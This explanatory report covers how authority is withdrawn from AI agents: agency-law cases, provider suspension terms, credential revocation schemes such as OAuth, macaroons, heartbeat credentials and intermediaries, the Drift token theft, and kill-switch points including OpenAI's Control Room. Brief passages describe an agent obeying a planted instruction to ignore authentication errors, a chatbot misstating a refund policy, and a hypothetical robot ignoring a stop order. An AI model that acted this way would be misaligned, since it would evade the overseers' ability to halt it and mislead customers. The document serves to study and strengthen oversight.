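A company's internal rules also give it limited protection. In 2026 an English court held that a company in a building group had to honour an indemnity (a promise to cover another firm's losses) that one of its employees had signed. The employee had actual authority, but Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business?* (2026) explains that apparent authority would have been enough even if the company's internal delegation had failed. But courts don't always side with the outsider. In 2011 Singapore's Court of Appeal decided that job title alone did not give a company's finance director apparent authority to borrow from several banks.

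### When the agent is software

Suppose the chain replaces Dana with an AI purchasing agent. The chain disconnects the agent at 10:00, but a subagent still has a login to the roaster's website and orders the beans at 10:04.

The law of agency fits AI agents badly. A legal agent has to be a person, which includes a company, and a textbook by Kleinberger (2011) rules out machines and computer programs even when they act as go-betweens. It's unclear what it would mean for a program to have notice or to believe something reasonably. The claim against Dana also has no equivalent when the agent is an AI, because nobody can sue an AI agent, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* points out. The chain bears the loss unless it has a claim against the company that sold it the agent.

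One answer is that the program is a tool and its acts are the user's own. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. The term covers any automated program, including ones far simpler than today's AI agents. On this view, the subagent's order is the chain's order, much as if a manager had placed it.

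A Canadian tribunal took a similar line in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. Principals who want to escape liability normally argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Air Canada instead argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, 2026) and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal handles minor claims like this one, so the case matters more as an illustration than as a precedent.

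In the most prominent recent American decision on AI agents, the court also described the agent as a tool. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim because the customer was the one using Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in that statute and on those facts, and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

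Other writers would apply agency law by analogy, without treating software as a person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a principal should manage how much authority its agent appears to have, since third parties couldn't trust agents if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) uses the analogy to protect users as well. It argues that a user who is allowed to visit a website may send an agent instead, and that the agent needs no permission of its own as long as it stays within the user's instructions. An agent that collected training data for its developer during the visit would exceed those instructions.

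The chain must pay for the 10:04 order under both approaches. Under the tool view, the order is the chain's own, and under the analogy, the roaster had no reason to doubt it. If the roaster had heard at 10:02, the chain would probably owe nothing under either approach, since a seller can hardly treat an order as genuine after the buyer has disowned it.

The approaches differ more when an order is unusual. Suppose the agent had bought fifty bags of beans a month for two years and then ordered five thousand. A strict tool view starts by holding users responsible for their malfunctioning equipment, although contract law gives some relief for mistakes the other side must have noticed. Under agency law, the outcome would depend partly on whether the roaster could reasonably think the chain had authorised such an order. The principal's past conduct would also count. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*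 suggests that a user's settings could serve as evidence of express authority, and that a user who keeps letting an agent do something might imply authority to do it again. It also describes responsibility for an AI agent's acts as unsettled in the United States.

The company that supplies the software could also be the legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. The court allowed claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday may be the agent of the employers who handed hiring tasks to its tools. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday* cautions that this doesn't make every vendor its customers' agent. Treating the vendor as the agent would solve some of the problems with revocation, because a company can receive notice, owe duties and pay damages. A principal could revoke by writing to the vendor and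 sue if the vendor carried on. But the ruling came early in an employment discrimination case, and a court might well refuse to extend it to a contract for coffee beans.

The tool view seems closer to what courts now do. It explains why the user is liable, but it is much less helpful in determining when the user can end that liability. The old rules about notice to third parties are still the best guide to that.

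### Suspension and termination in service contracts

A developer's right to take back a hosted model it has lent to a customer comes from their contract, since lending the model doesn't usually make the customer the developer's agent. The contract will normally distinguish suspension, which is a temporary stop, from termination, which ends the arrangement.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 let the company suspend a customer's access if the law required it, or to prevent a security risk or another credible risk of harm. OpenAI had to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer, but the terms set no minimum notice period. Either side could terminate the agreement if the other committed a serious breach and did not fix it within 30 days of hearing about it.

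Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in mid-2025, allowed it to end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. It could suspend access without waiting 30 days if it reasonably believed that the customer was breaking its usage rules or that the service was under attack. For suspensions, it promised only reasonable efforts to give written notice. Providers revise their terms often, so a customer needs to read the version in force at the time.

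Under both sets of terms, a customer might get 30 days' notice before an ordinary termination but no notice before a security suspension. A firm whose fallback plan depends on those 30 days is therefore unprepared for a sudden suspension.

Customers can be recallers too, and like the café chain, they may find it easier to stop using an agent than to get out of the contract. A firm with a three-year contract for an AI sales assistant at $2,000 a month can disconnect it today, but if 20 months remain, it may still owe $40,000. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown expects customers in this position to argue that the tool wholly failed to deliver what the provider promised. It also expects disputes over updates that make an agent slower or less accurate. Customers might challenge these as a breach of good faith even if the contract doesn't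 mention updates.

A provider that suspends a customer without grounds breaches the contract, and the usual remedy is damages. These may fall well short of the loss, because providers commonly cap their liability. For example, if the cap is the last 12 months' fees, a customer that paid $24,000 in that period and lost $40,000 from a wrongful two-week suspension would recover at most $24,000. Mayer Brown expects customers to try to get past such caps by alleging gross negligence, for example when an agent misreads an order for 10 chairs and buys one chair 1,000 times.

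Contracts can also leave customers paying for what an agent does before they can stop it. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those terms don't affect the roaster, which never signed them, but they could prevent the chain from passing the loss on to the provider.

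### If the other side ignores the recall

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how uncertain the remedies can be. Amazon sent a letter demanding that Perplexity keep its assistant out of Amazon's systems, but Perplexity did not comply. On 9 March 2026, a district judge found strong evidence of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out and destroy the data they had gathered, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge treated Amazon's refusal as valid whether or not its customers had given permission.

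The Ninth Circuit put that order on hold, then set it aside in the August ruling. On 10 September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the assistant out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 1 December a judge trimmed Amazon's amended complaint but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

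In that case the service wanted to end access that its customers wanted to continue. The ruling probably offers less protection to a vendor that keeps using a login after its own customer has withdrawn it. The Ninth Circuit treated the access as the customer's because the assistant was following the customer's instructions, and after a revocation the assistant no longer has instructions to follow. The customer could sue for breach of contract or seek an injunction ordering the vendor to stop. No court seems to have decided a case quite like this about an AI agent.

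The August opinion also left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its own terms, and Amazon soon relied on them. On 20 September, shoppers who sent Meta's shopping agent, Muse, to Amazon saw a page saying that using an unauthorised AI agent broke the conditions they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* notes that the conditions bind only the shopper, although Amazon's complaints were about Meta's conduct, including its apparent storing of customers' passwords. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries in a comment on McCarthy's article that users could face serious legal exposure if websites rely more on such terms. Amazon ultimately kept Muse out by refusing to serve it, which did not require a court order.

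### From the right to the fact

A principal's legal right to withdraw authority and its technical control over access can take effect at different times. Dana's authority ended legally when she took the phone call, but a program keeps its access until a system next checks its permission and refuses. Bucci and Lu warn that a system which checks only at the start of a session may allow actions after the authority for them has lapsed. If the subagent logged in to the roaster's website at 9:00 and the site doesn't check again, it will process the 10:04 order like any other.

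A credential may also leave out conditions in the original grant. The chain might have told its agent to buy only until Friday, and only from stock, but given it a login that allowed any purchase on any day. The roaster's computer enforces only the login's limits, so it would accept an order placed after Friday.

The chain could have avoided most of this by asking the roaster to cancel the login before 10:00 and then disconnecting the agent. It should also record the time of each step. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many disputes over agents' purchases will depend on what each party can prove. If the chain can't show when the roaster received notice, it may have to pay for the beans even if it gave notice in time.

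## Granting access that can be revoked

The café chain's subagent could order beans at 10:04 because the roaster's website still accepted its login. By then the chain had few ways to prevent the order. It had more options months earlier, when it decided what kind of credential to give the agent, how long the credential would last and whether the agent could share it.

### Lending through a forwarder

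The conflict between letting programs pass access on freely and taking it back later predates AI agents. Redell (1974) examined it in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, imagining a large shared computer whose users would rent programs and data to one another and sometimes sublet them. If a renter fell behind on the bill, the owner would want to take access back from the renter and everyone who had received it through the renter.

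Many computer scientists came to believe that access could not be revoked if it was granted through capabilities, in the older sense of tickets that programs hold. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this belief the Irrevocability Myth. The belief starts from two true statements: only the holder can remove a capability, and the capability alone is enough to get access. The paper's solution is never to hand over the real capability.

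In one example, Alice has access to an object called Carol and wants to lend it to Bob. She creates two small linked objects, a forwarder, which she gives to Bob, and a revoker, which she keeps. Bob's messages go through the forwarder and the revoker to Carol, so he can use the forwarder as if it were Carol. To end the loan, Alice tells the revoker to stop. The revoker drops its link to Carol, so Bob still has the forwarder but can't reach anything with it.

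This works even if Bob has shared his access. Bob never had direct access to Carol, so he can only give his friend Ted the forwarder, and the instruction that cuts off Bob also cuts off Ted, whether or not Alice knew about him. Miller and colleagues credit the method to Redell. The drawback is that Alice can't cut off Ted and keep Bob unless she gave each a separate forwarder. Each request also takes an extra step, although two operating systems built on capabilities, KeyKOS and EROS, reduced that overhead by storing the route.

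A forwarder only helps if the borrower can't reach the resource behind it directly. If the credential is like a door key that anyone can copy, revocation is impossible without changing the lock, as Miller and colleagues accept. Most AI agents hold credentials of this kind. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls them the worst kind, because they give broad access, they still work when copied elsewhere, and an attacker can persuade the agent to abandon the controls that protect them. The service that accepts the credential therefore has to act as the revoker.

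### How OAuth cancels a token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program act in someone's account without knowing the password. If the roaster supports it, a manager at the café chain can sign in to the roaster's website and approve the purchasing agent for placing orders. The roaster's authorization server then sends the agent's software an access token and a refresh token. The software attaches the access token to every order. When that token expires, often within an hour, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the manager again.

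*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, sets out the standard way to cancel either token. The program that holds the token sends it to an address at the authorization server and identifies itself. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates it. Servers must be able to revoke refresh tokens but only "should" be able to revoke access tokens. If a server can revoke both, cancelling the refresh token should also cancel every access token that came from the same approval. If those access tokens aren't cancelled, the agent can't renew its access but can go on ordering until its current access token expires.

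The standard was meant for apps whose users log out or uninstall them, and it is less suited to a principal who distrusts the agent. Only the program that holds a token can use this procedure to cancel it, and the chain can hardly rely on a misbehaving agent to do that. The manager would have to withdraw the approval on the roaster's website instead. OAuth allows this, but each service has to build its own page for it.

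A success message from the server is also weak evidence, because the server returns the same code whether it has just cancelled a working token or received one that was already invalid. Even when the server does cancel a token, the cancellation may reach some of the service's machines later than others.

How fast an access token stops working depends mostly on how the roaster's ordering system checks it. If the token is just a reference number, the ordering system checks it with the authorization server each time, so the first order after the cancellation fails. But a token can also contain the permissions, the expiry time and a digital signature. The ordering system can then check the signature without contacting any other system, so it can't detect that the manager has cancelled the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest either adding a connection between the ordering system and the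 authorization server, which the standard doesn't define, or using access tokens that expire quickly.

Asking the issuer every time is the better choice for most agents. An agent may spend several seconds deciding on each step, so a 50-millisecond lookup adds little delay, though it would annoy the operator of a busy website. The more serious drawback is dependence on the authorization server. If it breaks down, the ordering system has to refuse every order or accept tokens it can't check. Refusing, known as failing closed, is safer for the chain, but its cafés may run out of coffee.

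### Tokens that agents can narrow and pass on

An agent that starts many helpers may not want to contact the issuer about each one. Macaroons, a type of token that dates from 2014, allow the holder to add restrictions and pass the result on offline. The service starts with a secret key *k* and calculates a tag from the token's identifier:

tag₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose the purchasing agent wants a subagent to spend no more than $300. It adds that restriction and calculates

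tag₁ = HMAC(tag₀, "no more than $300").

The agent gives the subagent the identifier, the restriction and tag₁, but not tag₀. The roaster knows *k*, so it can repeat both calculations and confirm that the token is genuine. The subagent can use tag₁ to add more restrictions for a helper of its own, but it can't remove the $300 limit without tag₀. Biscuits are similar tokens that use public-key signatures, so a service can check one without knowing the issuer's secret.

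These tokens limit what each helper can do. Zhou and Zhang note that the cryptography prevents anyone further down the chain from expanding the permissions. But revocation doesn't automatically reach the tokens, because the purchasing agent made the subagent's token without contacting the roaster, so neither the roaster nor the chain has a list of the tokens in use.

The roaster could still refuse every token with the original identifier, which would disable all the descendants at once, much like Alice's revoker. But someone has to tell the roaster, and the roaster has to check each token against a list of cancelled identifiers. If ten suppliers accept the token, someone has to tell all ten. The chain would find it even harder to cut off just one subagent, unless that subagent's token contained something that set it apart from the others.

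A macaroon can also contain a condition that another server must confirm. If the café chain ran that server, it could refuse to confirm the condition. But Deochake (2026) points out in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* that a confirmation, once issued, remains valid until it expires. If the chain issued five-minute confirmations, it would in effect be using five-minute tokens.

Designers of agent systems have often settled for short-lived tokens. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents that uses Biscuits, leaves revocation to a later version and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, has described revocation across chains of tokens narrowed offline as "largely unsolved".

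### How long authority outlives revocation

If nobody tells a service about a revocation, the agent keeps its access until its token expires. In a delegation chain, access can last much longer than the lifetime of one token.

Suppose that tokens last 60 minutes, four agents form a chain, and each agent can issue a full-length token to the next. The first agent receives its token at 12:00. A moment later the principal revokes its access, so the issuer will refuse to renew that token. Each agent then waits until its own token has almost expired before issuing the next one:

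| Agent | Receives its token | Can act until |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12:00 | 13:00 |
| Second | Just before 13:00 | Just before 14:00 |
| Third | Just before 14:00 | Just before 15:00 |
| Fourth | Just before 15:00 | Just before 16:00 |

The principal's authority stayed in effect for almost four hours after it was revoked, although no token lasted more than one hour. In general, with *n* agents and a token lifetime of *T*, authority can last up to *n* × *T* after revocation, and there is no limit if the chain can grow indefinitely.

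Requiring each token to expire no later than the token it came from fixes this. All four agents then lose access by 13:00, and the deadline stays the same even if the chain is longer. With five-minute tokens, they lose access by 12:05, but without the rule they could continue for 20 minutes. These are worst cases, since a token revoked at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average.

Short lifetimes make more work for the issuer. An agent with five-minute tokens needs twelve renewals an hour, so 200 agents would send 2,400 requests an hour, compared with 200 for 60-minute tokens. If the issuer were down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token would lose access at some point, but only about one in six would with 60-minute tokens whose expiry times were evenly spread. Because a subagent's token can't outlast its parent's, a subagent that starts work four minutes into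 its parent's five-minute token gets a token for only one minute. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes five-minute tokens as workable if transactions finish quickly, but lists the renewal delay as a drawback.

Fast software can perform many operations in even a minute. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) measures this exposure as the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. In a simulation of agents that perform 100 operations per tick, tokens that lasted 60 ticks allowed 6,000 operations after revocation. That fell to 2,400 when the agents checked their tokens as they used them, with some delay, and to 500 when the issuer sent out a cancellation that took five ticks to arrive.

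Parakhin proposes limiting the number of times a token can be used. If a token allows 50 operations, the agent has to return to the issuer after the fiftieth, and the issuer can refuse to issue another token. The agent can therefore perform at most 50 operations after revocation, however fast it works. In the simulation it performed exactly 50, and the extra checks added 2–10% overhead.

Limiting each token to 50 operations seems a sensible way to handle fast agents, but 50 may be far too many when a single operation can delete a database. A careful issuer would allow one use for such actions and perhaps thousands for looking up prices. The limit also applies to each token separately, so ten subagents with a token each could perform 500 operations in total.

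### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, proposed a way to revoke access in under a minute without checking each action with the issuer. Every ten seconds, a parent agent sends its subagents a short signed message, called a heartbeat, that contains the number of the current ten-second period. To use a service, a subagent must present a recent heartbeat and use its own key to sign it together with a random number from the service. The service already has the parent's public key, so it can check both signatures, and it compares the period number with its own clock.

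To recall the access, the principal stops the parent. No new heartbeats arrive, the old ones go stale, and every subagent loses access without anyone having to find it. The longest that access can survive is

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε,

where *W*max is the greatest age the service accepts, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the error in the clocks. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a ten-second interval and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2.

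The paper also tests the design with subagents that run on a real language model, GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary one-hour tokens, five subagents made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent stopped. They could have continued for almost an hour, making about 14,000 more calls at the same pace. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then no more. In a larger test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, which was under the calculated limit of 20 seconds.

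Deochake also gave an agent a malicious instruction to ignore all authentication errors and continue. The agent obeyed and tried ten more calls, but the service refused them all. When the only protection was a set of rules inside the agent's own software, the agent completed 20 calls. The heartbeats slowed the agents by only 0.71% across five typical tasks.

The headline result, a 90-fold improvement, comes from comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute token, it is 7.5-fold. A service that checks every action with the issuer would do better than heartbeats or either token while the network is working. Heartbeats have a clearer advantage when the service can't reach the issuer, because the service needs only its clock and a key it already has.

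That clock has to be right, because if it runs 30 seconds slow, the limit rises from 40 seconds to 70. The parent's signing key also has to stay secret, so the design puts it in secure hardware. Anyone who stole the key could produce valid heartbeats forever, and the only remedy would be to tell each service to stop accepting the key. Every service also has to add the heartbeat check, and a roaster may not bother for one customer.

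The design is fail-closed, so services refuse requests when heartbeats stop arriving. They can't distinguish a parent stopped by its owner from one that has lost its connection, so even a legitimate group of agents stops work after 40 seconds without heartbeats. Occasional losses matter much less. When Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of its messages, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. Sending three heartbeats in advance cut this to 0.01%, but agents can still use those heartbeats after the parent stops, so the recall takes longer.

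A principal may also want to cut off one subagent and keep the others. Deochake does this by no longer sending heartbeats to that subagent. But in the protocol as the paper specifies it, all the subagents of one parent receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded subagent could keep working if another forwarded its copy. If an attacker controls the subagent, it is safer to have the services refuse its key.

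### Withdrawing one grant and leaving the others

So far, each agent in the delegation chains has had one parent. In a company, several agents may share a specialist. Suppose the café chain's purchasing agent and payroll agent each authorise the same payments agent. If the company then withdraws the purchasing agent's grant, it has to decide whether the payments agent should lose its access too.

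In *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, Chen and Su (2026) propose an OAuth extension for revoking access from whole chains of agents. They object that RFC 7009 cancels one token at a time and leaves subagents' tokens valid. Under their proposal, an administrator would send the authorization server an agent's identity, a reason and a "cascade depth". A depth of 0 revokes only that agent, and −1 also revokes everything below it. The administrator could also suspend the agent for a fixed period or remove only some of its permissions. The server would reply with a list of the agents revoked, the number of tokens and any failures. This is much better evidence of what was revoked than a success code alone.

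Chen and Su, who both work for China Mobile, published the proposal in April 2026, when it was still at an early stage. Its security section contained only "TBD", and that version expired on 29 October. The proposal also doesn't explain what should happen to an agent that has a second, independent grant. If the server followed the instruction to revoke everything below the purchasing agent, the payments agent would stop and the staff might not get their wages.

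Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, address this problem. They treat agents as points in a network and each grant as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. If *G* is the network and *e* the grant that the principal withdraws, the agents that should lose their authority are

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

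meaning those that a path reached before the withdrawal and no path reaches afterwards. The payments agent can still be reached through the payroll agent, so it keeps its access. An agent that depended entirely on the purchasing agent loses it, even if another company runs that agent.

To test the rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The runs produced 320 cases in which a shared agent had a second grant. VERA preserved all 320, while a cascade that revoked everything below the withdrawn grant preserved none. The cascade identified exactly the right agents in only 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals. Revoking only within one company's systems did so in 49%, and it missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary.

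Withdrawing several grants at once can leave an agent with access it should have lost. If the chain withdraws both the purchasing agent's grant and the payroll agent's, the payments agent should lose its access. But software that considers each withdrawal separately will find the other grant still in place each time, and will let the payments agent keep its access. When Liu and colleagues tried groups of withdrawals in random networks, this mistake left at least one agent with access in about 21% of the groups. Software can avoid the mistake by removing all the withdrawn grants from the network before working out which agents are still connected.

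VERA needs little computing time. Working out the result for 2,000 agents took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. A service needs to do this only when it receives a revocation, not for every action. However, the design doesn't cover how revocations are delivered, so a service that hasn't received one will keep accepting the old grant. It also assumes that any one grant is enough, so a company that requires two approvals for a payment would need a different rule. If the payments agent itself has been hacked, the chain will want to remove all its authority, including any that comes from the payroll agent.

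### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

A lender can give credentials to an intermediary instead of to the agent. The intermediary checks each request from the agent, adds the credential to those it allows, and sends them to the service. The agent can't pass on the credential because it never has it. This is the modern form of Alice's forwarder. To revoke access, the lender sets the intermediary to refuse the agent's requests, although a job that the agent has already queued elsewhere may still run.

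Zhou and Zhang describe two recent approaches. MiniScope passes on requests during a session without showing the agent any reusable credential. Under SUDP, which is stricter, the user approves a precise description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. If a chain had approved an order for fifty bags of beans, the custodian would not place an order for five thousand.

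A less restrictive option is to have a broker give the agent a separate token for each task. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that the broker first check the request against the maximum access the application is allowed. Because the agent holds the token, a thief could copy it, but it covers only one task and soon expires.

An intermediary also keeps a complete record of what it has allowed, which matters when agents copy or replace themselves. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two successors. If each successor inherits the full grant, together they can spend 200. In their design, a central ledger divides the budget between the successors, and a broker checks the ledger before every protected action. When the principal cuts off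 an agent, all its descendants lose their authority, including any that were offline at the time and return later. Restoring an old copy of the software doesn't restore its old permissions. These guarantees hold only if every protected action goes through the broker, so a single password accidentally left on the agent's machine would defeat them.

The intermediary needs good information as well as control. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, consider an agent whose credential is valid but whose parent has been hacked. They propose restricting what the agent can do as soon as the alert arrives, and refusing its request if information about the parent is missing or out of date. The paper illustrates its model with worked examples but includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how often missing information would block legitimate work.

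Every approach moves the cost somewhere:

| How the service decides | Longest access after revocation | Cost in delay | If the central system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer about each action | Close to zero, apart from delays between the issuer's own machines | One network request per action | All work stops, or the service accepts tokens it can't check |
| Accepts 60-minute tokens that can't outlast their parent | 60 minutes | One renewal an hour | Agents continue until their tokens expire, up to 60 minutes later |
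| Accepts five-minute tokens that can't outlast their parent | Five minutes | Twelve renewals an hour | Agents continue for up to five minutes |
| Requires a heartbeat every ten seconds | 40 seconds with accurate clocks | A few milliseconds per action | Subagents stop within 40 seconds of losing their parent |
| Receives requests only through an intermediary | Close to zero for new requests | One extra step per action | All work stops, and a thief who breaks in may obtain every credential |

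An intermediary that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. The chain can reduce this downtime by running a second intermediary, but then it has to send each revocation to both. The intermediary is probably worth it for actions such as payments, where a mistake is expensive and a short delay is harmless. For reading public prices, a token that lasts an hour would be enough.

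*Agent Authenticator* proposes another way to prevent theft, by keeping a secret key inside hardware attached to the agent's computer. Services would require proof that the key was present, and the agent could use the key but couldn't copy it. A person would also sign a statement of what the agent may do and approve sensitive actions one by one. The lender would still have to revoke access separately, but could do so by disabling one device instead of an unknown number of copies of the key.

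### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift was an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to the companies' systems, especially the customer records they kept with Salesforce. Each company approved this access through OAuth, and Salesloft stored the resulting tokens, which gave it access to the records of hundreds of businesses.

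Attackers stole those tokens. Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers had got into its account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, and had later reached Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

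On 20 August, twelve days after the attackers' first known use of the tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, which ended that route into the records. Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference, because someone with a refresh token can keep obtaining new ones. Even if every access token had kept working for an hour after it was revoked, that would have added only about 0.3% to the twelve days. Heartbeats wouldn't have helped before 20 August either. In Deochake's own test of a stolen credential, the thief and the real agent both had access until the principal stopped the parent. Keys locked in hardware might have prevented the attackers from using the tokens on their own machines, although intruders inside Drift's systems could perhaps have used the keys there.

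The attackers had also used some of Drift's tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens on 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce ones. Okta, which has a commercial interest because it sells identity software, blames the lack of a standard protocol for an organisation to tell others connected to it that it has revoked a credential.

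Revoking Drift's tokens also did not disable the other credentials in the stolen data. Customers had pasted passwords and access keys into support requests, and the attackers searched for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

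## Stopping an agent while it is running

Cancelling a credential blocks one of the ways an agent can act, but a lender who sees an agent doing damage may want to stop the agent itself. A running agent has several parts, often on different companies' machines. The model chooses each step, and an ordinary program called the harness carries it out over the network with whatever credentials it holds. An operator can interrupt this process at the model, the harness, the network or the credentials, and what keeps running depends on which one they choose.

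### Five places to break the loop

The simplest method is to tell the agent to stop. If it complies, it can wind down in an orderly way, perhaps cancelling a half-finished booking, which no other method allows. But this relies on the agent's judgment, and Carey's faulty robot would ignore the order. OpenAI also found that a model it had built for long tasks remembered instructions less reliably as a run went on, according to IT Brief UK. This is probably less of a problem for a new order to stop than for a standing one. An agent told in the morning to stop after spending $500 may have lost track of the limit by evening.

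Whoever runs the computer can end the agent's process, whatever the model outputs, and the harness then takes no further steps. But subagents on other machines keep running, and requests the agent has already sent are still processed. Many servers also run a supervisor program that restarts stopped processes, so the agent may be running again within seconds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar concern from the workshop, that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that works through several tools and services.

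A "cancel" button may do less than ending a process. Galtea's documentation page *Cancel a job* explains that the company's software removes a waiting job from the queue, but a running job stops only at its next checkpoint, and anything it has already created remains. An answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's help site, calls cancelling a background request to a model "advisory". Some requests finish anyway, and the customer's software should discard the results. Discarding a paragraph of text is easy, but if the result is an instruction to pay an invoice, the harness has to check for the cancellation before it acts.

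The company that runs the model can refuse to produce more output. The harness keeps running but receives no new decisions. It can finish the step it already has, and any ordinary script the agent started, such as one that deletes old files, will continue because it doesn't need a model. The harness could also switch to a different model if it can reach one.

Cutting the agent's network connection stops it from contacting anything new. If its model runs on another company's machines, the agent also loses access to the model. The agent may still alter files on its own computer, and outside services will still process jobs they have already received. If the operator's logs travel over the same connection, the operator can no longer see what the agent is doing.

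Credentials have to be cancelled service by service, and this can be slow even for specialists. In May 2026 a reporter told the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that keys to its cloud accounts were in a public code repository, after nine emails from the researcher who found them had gone unanswered. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that CISA had to write its response plan during the incident. Replacing the keys took longer than CISA expected because its systems were complex and connected to those of other agencies and companies. CISA advises others on security, so a café chain would probably struggle too.

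| Where to intervene | What stops | What continues | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent | Whatever the agent agrees to stop | Anything it ignores, forgets or misunderstands | The agent's |
| Its process | The harness on that machine | Subagents elsewhere, requests already sent, automatic restarts | Whoever runs the machine |
| Its model output | New decisions from that model | The harness, scripts it has started, the step it already has | Whoever runs the model |
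| Its network connection | New contact with outside services | Work on the agent's own machine, jobs that outside services have accepted | Whoever runs the network |
| Its credentials | New requests to services that have processed the cancellation | The agent itself, its other access, jobs already in a queue | Every service that accepts the credentials |

A developer that runs its own agents on its own machines can use most of these directly. The café chain that rents a purchasing agent can tell the agent to stop and can ask suppliers to cancel its logins, but the vendor controls the process and the network, and a third company may run the model. Before signing the contract, the chain should find out whom to call at those companies outside business hours.

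### OpenAI's Control Room

The most fully described system for stopping agents is Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026. It tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research infrastructure and can stop a job by withholding model output from it.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a system called Control Room to stop research jobs, such as training experiments, tests of finished models and large data-processing tasks. OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run. When the job starts, its code asks Control Room for a unique identifier. The job sends this identifier with each request for model output to an inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To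 stop the job, a monitoring system or a researcher sends its identifier to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. The engine then refuses the job's later requests.

The identifier lets OpenAI stop one job without disturbing others. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that one job may use several models on different engines, and that one engine may serve several jobs. Switching off an engine would therefore stop unrelated jobs, and might leave part of the job that caused the problem running.

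OpenAI built the stop into the few pieces of code that all of its research inference passes through, rather than into each research program, because many teams write those programs and change them often. The stop therefore works even if the research program is full of bugs. This is close to Carey's advice to make shutdown depend on one small piece of code that someone has checked.

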